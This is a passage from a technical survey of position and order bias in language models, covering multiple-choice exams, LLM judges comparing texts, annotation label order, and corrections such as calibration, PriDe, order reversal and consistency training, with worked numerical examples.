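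Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured placement ranges in newer and larger models. They used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, the same four-option exam that Zheng and colleagues used, and set the temperature to 0. The models answered directly or step by step, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the placement range in percentage points, with the models' separate reasoning modes switched off:

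| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
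| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The largest range, 56.9 points, is for the smallest model, whose accuracy fell sharply when the correct answer moved from A to B. Much of this effect came from the worked examples, since the range was 15.3 points without them. If some letters are correct more often than others in the examples, a model may pick up a preference it wouldn't otherwise have.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to position, but although the smallest model is clearly the worst, the trend among the others is weak. When answering directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had a range of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. Answering step by step helped more consistently. Without examples, it reduced the range in six of the eight models, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose. With examples, GPT-5.2 did worse when answering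 step by step than when answering directly.

Results in English don't carry over reliably to other languages. When answering step by step without examples, GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Even Qwen3-1.7B had a slightly smaller range than GPT-5.2 in Chinese, at 19.5 points. Qwen3-32B's range was only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's range stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 points in all five languages.

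The tests in the other languages used only 1,425 questions each. For a model with 80% accuracy, random errors alone in four separate samples of this size would produce a range of about two points between the highest and lowest scores. This could account for DeepSeek-V4's differences between languages but not for GPT-5.2's result in Chinese. The study doesn't explain that result, and repeating the test with other Chinese prompts would help to show whether it reflects a general weakness.

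### Are reasoning models immune?

Li and colleagues also describe reasoning models as "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested this by switching on the reasoning modes of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The V4 result is weak evidence because the model's range was already small without reasoning. V3.2 had a range of up to 12.4 points in Japanese without reasoning, and its accuracy became more even with reasoning on. They tested GPT-5.2, which had the largest remaining position bias in Chinese, only with reasoning off.

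Similar accuracy across placements also doesn't establish that the answers are stable. The placement range is close to zero if few answers change, but also if many change without favouring any place. Luna's results show that the second case is possible. To support the claim of immunity, the researchers would also need to report flip rates and compare them with those from repeated calls.

The exam is also a favourable setting, because its questions have one correct answer that a good model can often work out. Reasoning can turn an uncertain first impression into a clear decision, which a preference for one position does not change. Reasoning may not have this effect when the options are almost equally good. In Huang's moral dilemmas, for example, some preference for a word or position usually remained after reasoning.

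### Judging two similar texts

Developers often use a language model as a judge that compares two texts and picks the better one. In April, Lech Mazur (2026) launched a benchmark in which each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the decisive pairs. GPT-5.4 had the highest reversal rate, at 66%.

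Random choice is a useful point of comparison here. Suppose a judge has no preference for a place and picks one story with probability p in either order. Two independent calls then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is at most 50%, when p = 0.5. The median of 45% could therefore come from judges that can barely tell the stories apart and choose almost at random. GPT-5.4's 66% is above the 50% limit, which implies a preference for one position. A judge that ignored the stories would have to pick one position 78% of the time to reach 66%, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. A judge that always picked the same position would reverse its choice of story in 100% of pairs.

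The benchmark is designed to compare stories of nearly equal quality. Two edits of the same story may differ so little that neither is clearly better, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the same judges would reverse a choice between a good story and a poor one.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, studied a wider range of comparisons, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and more than 150,000 judgments. They ran some comparisons three times with the answers in the same order and concluded that random variation didn't explain the order effects. How often a judge changed its choice when the answers were swapped varied greatly by judge and task, and the same judge could favour the first answer in one task and the second in another. Order effects depended much more on the gap in quality between the two answers than on the length of the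 texts, which made little difference.

Part of that last finding follows from how the team calculated quality. The quality gap is the distance between an answer writer's win rate and 50%, and a reversed judgment counts as half a win for each side. Suppose one writer wins 80 of 100 comparisons in both orders and the judge reverses itself in the other 20. The win rate is 80% + 10% = 90%, a gap of 40 points. If the judge reverses itself in 60 comparisons and the writer wins the other 40, the win rate is 40% + 30% = 70%, a gap of only 20 points. The writer's answers could be equally good in both cases. More reversals can therefore shrink the measured gap, as well as result from a small one. Having people or a different judge measure quality would avoid this problem.

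Shi and colleagues also score how strongly a judge favours one place. Let r be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the second answer both times, and p the share in which it picks the first both times. Before rescaling, their score is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

This score again mixes how often the judge changes its verdict with which position it favours. A judge that changes its verdict in 40% of pairs when the answers are swapped, favouring the first position in half of those pairs and the second in the other half, scores zero. To avoid being misled, the researchers also report the share of consistent judgments.

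The direction of an order effect can depend on the options being compared. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested how language models choose between résumés and between colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, but later options when the quality was lower. Averaging results across good and poor sets of options could therefore hide two opposite preferences. With three options, the models also tended to favour the middle one.

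### Making the same questions harder

Comparing different benchmarks can't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino came closer in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) by varying the difficulty of the same questions. They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The easy version of the prompt included a passage with the answer, and the harder version left out the passage.

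They added two English tasks that depend on people's opinions. In one, the model had to choose the answer that people had rated higher. In the other, it saw two replies from an online debate and had to choose the one that had changed the original poster's mind, without seeing the original post. The table gives each model's accuracy with the right answer first, minus its accuracy with the right answer second, in percentage points:

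| Model | Questions with passage | Questions without passage | Rated answers | Debate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

Removing the passage increased the size of the order effect in all five models, and in two of them the preference also switched from the first answer to the second. Llama's increase is uncertain because the model often failed to give a valid answer, 507 times when the correct answer came first and 2,026 times when it came second. If these invalid responses count as errors, the difference in their number could account for about 20 of the 37 points.

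All five models strongly favoured the second debate reply. Averaged over the two orders, their accuracy was only 50% to 62%, so they could hardly tell which reply had been persuasive, and the order decided many of the answers. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online debates that a stronger argument often follows the one it answers. The results support the claim that order matters more when the evidence for an answer is weaker. They don't show that order effects grow "exponentially" with uncertainty, as Labruna and colleagues claim, because the study had no numerical scale of uncertainty on which to fit such a curve.

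### Reordering the labels in text annotation

Researchers also use language models to label large collections of text, which is the closest of these tasks to business classification. In *Old Experience Helps*, Linzhuo Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical abstracts into new findings, technical advances and interesting hypotheses. Li then reordered the options, moved the labelled lines around, or asked which categories did not apply.

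In these tests, the model with 8 billion parameters changed 10.5% to 25.4% of its labels, depending on the test, and the one with 405 billion changed just over 5% on average. These figures include the negated question, so they don't measure order alone. Labels generally changed most often for interesting hypotheses, the rarest category, with 62 of the 816 abstracts. An overall flip rate can therefore look acceptable even when labels are unreliable for a small class, which may be the one of most interest.

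Such changes can alter a study's conclusions. Li used the labels to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. With the 8-billion-parameter model's original labels, technical advances received about 6% fewer citations, which was not statistically significant. With one reordering of the options, they received about 28% fewer, which was significant. With another reordering, the difference was again not significant. The 6% and 28% estimates both had wide margins of error, so they differ less than the change in significance suggests. But a researcher who ran the annotation once would have reported whichever result that order produced.

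Counting changed labels misses cases where a model keeps the same label but becomes more or less sure of it. To capture these cases, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked five open models for each label 100 times in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they become more different. The tasks included detecting irony and rating how polite or offensive a text is.

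Reversing the list of labels had a larger effect than rewriting the question as a request with the word "please", though neither change alters the meaning. Reversing the labels produced divergences of 0.12 to 0.36 for offensiveness, 0.17 to 0.60 for politeness and 0.14 to 0.48 for irony, while the rewritten question produced 0.04 to 0.18 across the same tasks.

Li, Papay and Klinger gave some of the same instructions to people, with ten annotators for each text and version. Reversing the labels for offensiveness produced a divergence of 0.32, the same as the average across all types of change. With only ten answers per text, chance differences between groups of annotators probably make up much of this figure, so it can't be compared directly with the models' results. A separate statistical test found that reversing the offensiveness labels did affect people's answers, but shuffling the emotion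 labels in another task had no detectable effect. Label order seems to affect people, but less than it affects these models.

### Why the figures differ so much

The same preference can produce almost any of these figures. Suppose a model leans towards whatever is listed first by 1.0 in log-odds. In the additive model, its answer then changes only if its real leaning s is between −1 and 1. Consider three kinds of two-option question:

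| Question | Real leaning s | Probability when listed first | Probability when listed second | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | No |
| Moderate | 2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | No |
| Close | 0.5 | 81.8% | 37.8% | Yes |

An easy exam might have 90 clear questions, 8 moderate ones and 2 close ones. If only the close ones flip, the flip rate is 2%, and if the model leans towards the right answer each time, its accuracy differs by two points between the orders. The same model would have a flip rate of 60% on a set of near-ties with 10 clear questions, 30 moderate ones and 60 close ones. This difference in how close the questions are is the main reason GPT-5.2 can have a placement range of 3.6 points on English exam questions while judges of nearly identical stories reverse about half of their choices.

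The choice of measure can widen or hide the difference. If the model favoured the first place in half of the near-ties and the second place in the other half, their flip rate would still be 60%, but accuracy could be the same in both orders. Asking each question in more orders raises the flip rate, because an answer has more chances to change. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka get still larger best-to-worst gaps because they choose the most helpful and most harmful order separately for each question.

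Most published figures also ignore changes in probability that leave the answer the same. In the easy exam above, changing the order alters only 2% of the answers but moves the probability by 6.3 percentage points on average. In the set of near-ties, the average is 33 points. With a threshold of 90%, a classifier would treat every moderate question differently in the two orders. A company that sorts mostly clear refund requests should expect few answers to change, but it still needs to compare the probabilities in different orders on its own messages, especially those near its threshold.

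## Corrections for order effects

The simplest correction is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore the order of the options. This needs no extra calls, but it can make the bias worse. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey) reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose between two responses and picked the second about 61% of the time. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position biases increased the bias towards the second option by more than five percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, models given such an instruction chose A only 26.6% of the time.

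Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. The standard deviation of its recall across labels, a measure of imbalance between them, rose from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on a science exam. These increases are small, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. In Padolsey's tests, neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by four to seven points, though a clear preference often remained. Asking the question more than once or adjusting the probabilities afterwards is more dependable.

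### Asking in both orders

With two possible answers, a program can cancel a fixed preference with two calls per message:

1. Ask with "refund" listed first and record its probability.
2. Ask with "refund" listed second and record its probability again.
3. Convert both probabilities to log-odds, average them and convert the result back.

Suppose the two probabilities are 99.3% and 73.1%. Their log-odds are about 5 and 1, which average to 3, or a probability of 95.3%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives only 86.2%.

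If the additive model holds, 95.3% is the right figure. The two log-odds are then s + b and s − b, where s is the real leaning and b the preference for the first position, so their average is s. Averaging the probabilities doesn't cancel the preference, because a probability near 100% has little room to rise. Here the preference adds 4 points to the correct 95.3% in one order and subtracts 22 in the other, so the plain average is 9 points too low.

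With two options, the average probability and the average log-odds always favour the same answer. The average probability is above 50% only if the first probability is greater than 1 minus the second, and the average log-odds is above zero under the same condition. The two averages can lead to different decisions at other thresholds. At 90%, a program would forward this message with one average and not with the other. The average probability is also the chance that the model answers "refund" when the program picks the order at random.

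Averaging log-odds works best with token probabilities. If a tester can only sample answers, and all 100 calls return "refund", the estimated log-odds are infinite. Adding 0.5 to the count for each possible answer makes the estimate finite, but it then depends on the number of calls. It is 5.3 after 100 unanimous answers and 3.0 after ten.

### Measuring the preference with an empty input

Asking every question twice doubles the computation. If the model's preference is similar for every message, a program can measure it once and subtract it each time. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this for GPT-3, measuring the preference with an input that had no content. Their prompt contained one negative and one positive film review, each with its label, followed by "N/A" in place of the next review. A model with no preference would give "positive" a probability of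 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

Their method, contextual calibration, divides each class probability by the probability of that class for the empty input, then renormalises. Suppose a real review gets 55% for "positive". Dividing gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative. After renormalising, positive has 43%, so the answer changes to negative. The method subtracts ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48 from the log-odds of "positive" for every review. For a program that needs only a decision, moving the threshold from 50% to 61.8% has the same effect.

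"Calibration" here means removing a preference, much like zeroing a set of scales before weighing. It doesn't ensure that the model's probabilities match its accuracy or the stated odds.

Much of the preference in this study came from the order of the examples rather than the order of the options. GPT-3 tended to repeat the label of the last example, and swapping two examples lowered the accuracy of a small version from 88.5% to 51.3%. An empty input can also measure preferences among listed options if the list and its order are the same for every message, as in a refund classifier. This method works less well for exams, because the options change with each question.

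The gains were sometimes large. The biggest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting texts into 14 topics without examples rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. There was little to gain where the model already did well, and its accuracy on film reviews with eight examples fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty input also matters. In one test with film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged three empty inputs, which requires three extra calls per prompt, regardless of how many messages the model then classifies.

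Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias from an empty input such as "N/A", but that input may itself favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both the question and the sentence with "N/A" makes the two texts identical, which the model tends to take as a sign that they match. The correction lowered the accuracy of a small PaLM 2 model on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. Using random words instead of "N/A" gave 65.6%, still worse than no correction.

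### Estimating the preference from real inputs

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the preference from real messages. Their method, batch calibration, averages the model's log-probability for each class over a batch and subtracts that average from each message's log-probability. It needs token probabilities but no extra calls or labelled examples. About ten inputs were enough for good results, and a running average can keep the estimate up to date. Across 13 tasks, the small PaLM 2 model had an average accuracy of 66.2% without calibration, which batch calibration raised to 74.4% and contextual calibration lowered to 62.4%. Batch calibration raised a larger version's accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1%.

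The method's weakness is that it treats any uneven average as a preference. Suppose that 90% of a company's messages are refund requests, with log-odds of 3, and the other 10% have log-odds of −3. The model has no preference, but the average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. Subtracting it leaves the refund requests with log-odds of 0.6, so their probability falls from 95.3% to 64.6%. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the correction by a strength chosen on labelled examples, where a strength of zero means no correction. This version could avoid the problem, but unlike the basic method, it needs labels.

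PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed, avoids the problem by rotating the options on a small sample of questions:

1. Take about 5% of the questions and ask each one in all its rotations.
2. For each label, average the log-probabilities across the rotations.
3. Turn these averages into probabilities with the softmax formula, then average them over the sampled questions. The result is the estimated preference for each label.
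4. Ask every other question once, divide each label's probability by the estimated preference and renormalise.

In a full set of rotations, every option appears beside every label once. The model's real leanings therefore add the same total to each label, and any difference between the labels must come from the label preference. In the refund example, the log-odds of label A are 5 when A means "refund" and −1 after the swap, when A means "no refund". The average is 2, which equals b. If the model then gives 88% for "refund" at A on a new message, or log-odds of 2, subtracting b leaves 0, so its real leaning on that message is 50%.

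For 10,000 four-option questions, PriDe needs 500 × 4 + 9,500 = 11,500 calls, compared with 40,000 for rotating the options in every question and 240,000 for using all 24 orders. The saving depends on having token probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't return them at the time, so Zheng and colleagues approximated each distribution by sampling 100 answers.

The estimates were stable whether they came from 2% or 20% of the questions, and they transferred reasonably well to other subjects, with slight losses of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But PriDe subtracts the same average preference from every question, so it overcorrects some and undercorrects others.

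Zheng and colleagues also compared PriDe with averaging the probabilities over all rotations. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had been unsure of, whereas averaging also changed confident answers and made the probabilities more even. They compare averaging to combining the opinions of several experts. The additive model explains the more even probabilities more simply, since averaging probabilities also lowered 95.3% to 86.2% in the refund example.

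### Reversing a list of four options

Wei and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only two calls to the model, whatever the number of options. It runs each question with the options in their original order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product. When the reversal moved the options' contents but left the labels in place, the correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on all six of their tests, by 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points over its average for the two orders.

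Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so this reversal product is closely related to averaging log-odds. To get a class probability, a program should take the square root of each product before renormalising. Without the square root, 99.3% and 73.1% combine to 99.8%, because their log-odds are added to give 6 instead of averaged to give 3.

With two options, reversal cancels any fixed preference. With four, it moves the option at A to D and the one at B to C, so each option gets the average preference of those two places. Ok and colleagues worked out which preferences this removes. The table gives some examples in units of log-probability:

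| Preference | A | B | C | D | Left for options at A and D | Left for options at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from first to last | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| First half over second half | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends over middle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A over all others | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A preference disappears if A and D have opposite values and B and C do too. A preference for both ends of the list is unchanged. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both ends, so an option in the middle is still at a disadvantage.

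Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of known shapes to the scores of real models on MMLU questions. A preference that declined from front to back or alternated between places didn't change any of the reversal product's answers, but the product did not remove a preference for the first and last places. PriDe largely removed every shape they tried. The models' own preferences were mixtures of shapes, and reversal left about half of their size on average. Averaging log-probabilities over all four rotations would cancel any fixed preference, because every option would appear once in every place, but it takes four calls to the model.

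### Voting when only the answers are available

A program without access to token probabilities can ask the question with the options in every rotation and choose the option that gets the most votes. If the set of orders is fixed and ties aren't broken by position, the vote gives the same result whichever order the question arrived in. Its flip rate is therefore always zero, which doesn't show whether voting improved the answers.

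Adding up each option's probabilities across rotations can give the right answer when a vote is tied. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so heat, light, solar and electrical energy each got one vote. In the three rotations that the model got wrong, heat's probabilities still add up to 1.20, while no other option's add up to more than about 0.7. Heat was also the top answer in the first rotation, so the correct answer, heat, has the highest total.

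Wei and colleagues offer a method that takes less computation and works for models that return only text. They first use about 200 questions to find the label that the model chooses most often. If the model's first answer to a new question is that label, the program uses the model's answer with the options in reverse order instead. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer. When the contents of the options were reversed, this method helped PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro on most tests, but all six models lost between 0.2 and 5.8 points on Winogrande, which has two options.

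Wei and colleagues can't fully explain these losses, but the method clearly fails to remove the influence of order when there are two options and the model always answers A. The program rejects the first A, reverses the list and accepts the next A, which now stands for the option originally listed second. It therefore always chooses that option.

### How the corrections compare

Ok and colleagues compared several of these corrections on open-weight models, using tests with at least three options. They estimated the preferences from 5% of the questions and measured the results on the rest. For batch calibration, they used a variant that averages over rotated questions, which avoids mistaking an uneven answer key for a preference. The third column gives the share of model pairs whose ranking changed between rotations, and the last two give changes in percentage points:

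| Correction | Placement range (points) | Rankings that change (%) | Accuracy | Stably wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4 | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 | 10.5 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

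PriDe greatly reduced the placement range but left the flip rate almost unchanged. On average, 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The range shrank because, among questions that had flipped before the correction, the share of answers on the model's favourite letter fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. A tester who looked only at the placement range would wrongly think that PriDe had made the answers much more stable.

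The reversal product made answers more stable. With it, 15.9% of all questions stopped flipping and only 0.9% started, which cut flips by about a third. But 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer, which accounts for the 6.2-point rise in stably wrong answers.

Accuracy could still rise because the model settled on the right answer to most of the other questions. Nearly two in five of the newly stable errors were on questions that the model had answered wrongly in every rotation before the correction, only switching between wrong answers. In nine out of ten cases, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often across all its calls.

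However, the combined answer no longer shows which decisions were close enough to change with the order. A company can keep this useful warning by storing both original answers and sending disagreements to a person.

Combining PriDe or batch calibration with the reversal product gave the smallest placement ranges, as expected if each removes something the other leaves. But these combinations didn't reduce changes in ranking more than the reversal product alone.

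### A separate question for each label

Another approach is to ask about each label separately instead of listing them all in one prompt. Li had Llama models sort biomedical abstracts into three categories, and also tried asking a separate question for each category, such as "Is the main contribution of this paper 'Technical Advance'?" Li then divided each probability of "yes" by the sum of all three. This method requires one call per label and access to token probabilities. Because each prompt contains only one label, the order of the labels can't affect the result.

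The raw probabilities need not add up to 1, because the model can say yes to every label or to none. For an abstract about health priorities in Oregon, Llama-3.1-8B's normalised probabilities were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337. Nearly equal shares like these could come from three raw probabilities of about 0.9, which would suggest that the categories overlap, or from three of about 0.1, which would suggest that none of them fits. A program should therefore keep the raw probabilities as well.

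A preference for "yes" or "no" also remains. Suppose a model's real leanings towards three labels are 2, 0 and −2 in log-odds, and it has a preference for "yes" of 2:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", no preference | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| After normalising | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| "Yes", preference of 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.36 |
| After normalising | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

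The preference doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for every label, but it makes the labels look much harder to tell apart. This affects the reliability score that Li calculates from the normalised probabilities p₁ to p_k, where k is the number of labels:

R = Σ pᵢ ln(k pᵢ)

The score is 0 when all labels have equal probabilities, and Li treats values below 0.06 as close to guessing. In this example, the preference for "yes" lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.04, although the model's real leanings are the same.

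Asking each question once with "yes" first and once with "no" first would double the number of queries and cancel only a preference for the first or second position. Yes/no questions also prevent the model from comparing the labels, which could matter when the question asks for a paper's main contribution.

### Training for consistency

In 2026, several teams trained models to give the same answer regardless of the order of the options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The training program puts each question's options in several orders, samples several answers to each version and translates the letters back into the options they stand for. In multiple-choice questions, an answer earns a consistency reward if it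 matches the option chosen most often in the whole group. When the model judges two texts, the reward depends on how often pairs of its answers agree.

If a model answers "heat" in three orders and "light" in the fourth, the consistency reward makes "heat" more likely, which is correct for the radiator question. If "light" were the most common answer, the same reward would reinforce the mistake. The method adds this reward to a separate one, but agreement across orders alone doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

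*ConsistRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that judge responses, producing training labels from the models' own consistent judgments. In its test, a judge gets credit for a comparison only if it reaches the same verdict in both orders. The score rose by 5.3 points with this training, compared with 1.4 for a simpler form of fine-tuning.

A judge may also learn to ignore order if it sees the responses in random order during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared a judge trained this way, Rubric-ARM, with others. Another judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.8% on a test with the responses in one order and 29.6% in another, while Rubric-ARM's scores stayed close together. Random order was only one part of Rubric-ARM's training, so the comparison can't show how much the random order contributed.

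Training moves the cost to the start. Afterwards, each question needs only one call, but the company must be able to train the model. These are the costs of the main corrections for a question with four options:

| Correction | Calls per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 1 | Answers |
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus 3 per prompt | Token probabilities |
| Batch calibration | 1 | Token probabilities, a batch of inputs |
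| PriDe | About 1.15 | Token probabilities |
| Reversal product | 2 | Token probabilities |
| Vote over rotations | 4 | Answers |
| Separate question for each label | 4 | Token probabilities |
| Consistency training | 1 after training | Ability to train the model |

Repeated sampling can replace token probabilities, but it multiplies the number of calls. Voting is usually more practical for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns no token probabilities.

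### Stated odds after correcting for order

Removing the effect of order doesn't make a model follow the odds in the prompt. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and we correct for this by averaging its answers over both orders. For a coin flip, it gives heads 100% when heads comes first and 0% when tails comes first. The average is 50%, which is correct for a fair coin. But the average is also 50% for a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, because the model's answers don't depend on the odds.

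The next table compares three invented models on the 70:30 coin. The first two have probabilities of 99.9% instead of 100%, so that their log-odds are finite:

| Model | Heads listed first | Heads listed second | After averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first option | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Picks the likelier side | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Follows the odds but leans towards the first option | 86% | 46% | 70% |

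Only the third model has the correct underlying leaning, ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, along with a preference of 1 for the first position. Averaging removes that preference and recovers 70%. The first model has only a position preference, so averaging leaves it with no leaning at all. The second model has no order effect, so averaging does not reduce its 30-point error.

A test with a fair coin can't distinguish the first model from the third, since both give 50% after averaging. A tester has to use uneven odds and also reverse them. With a 30:70 coin, the third model's corrected probability of heads falls to 30%, while the first model's stays at 50%. In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o behaved like the second model and always chose the more likely answer.
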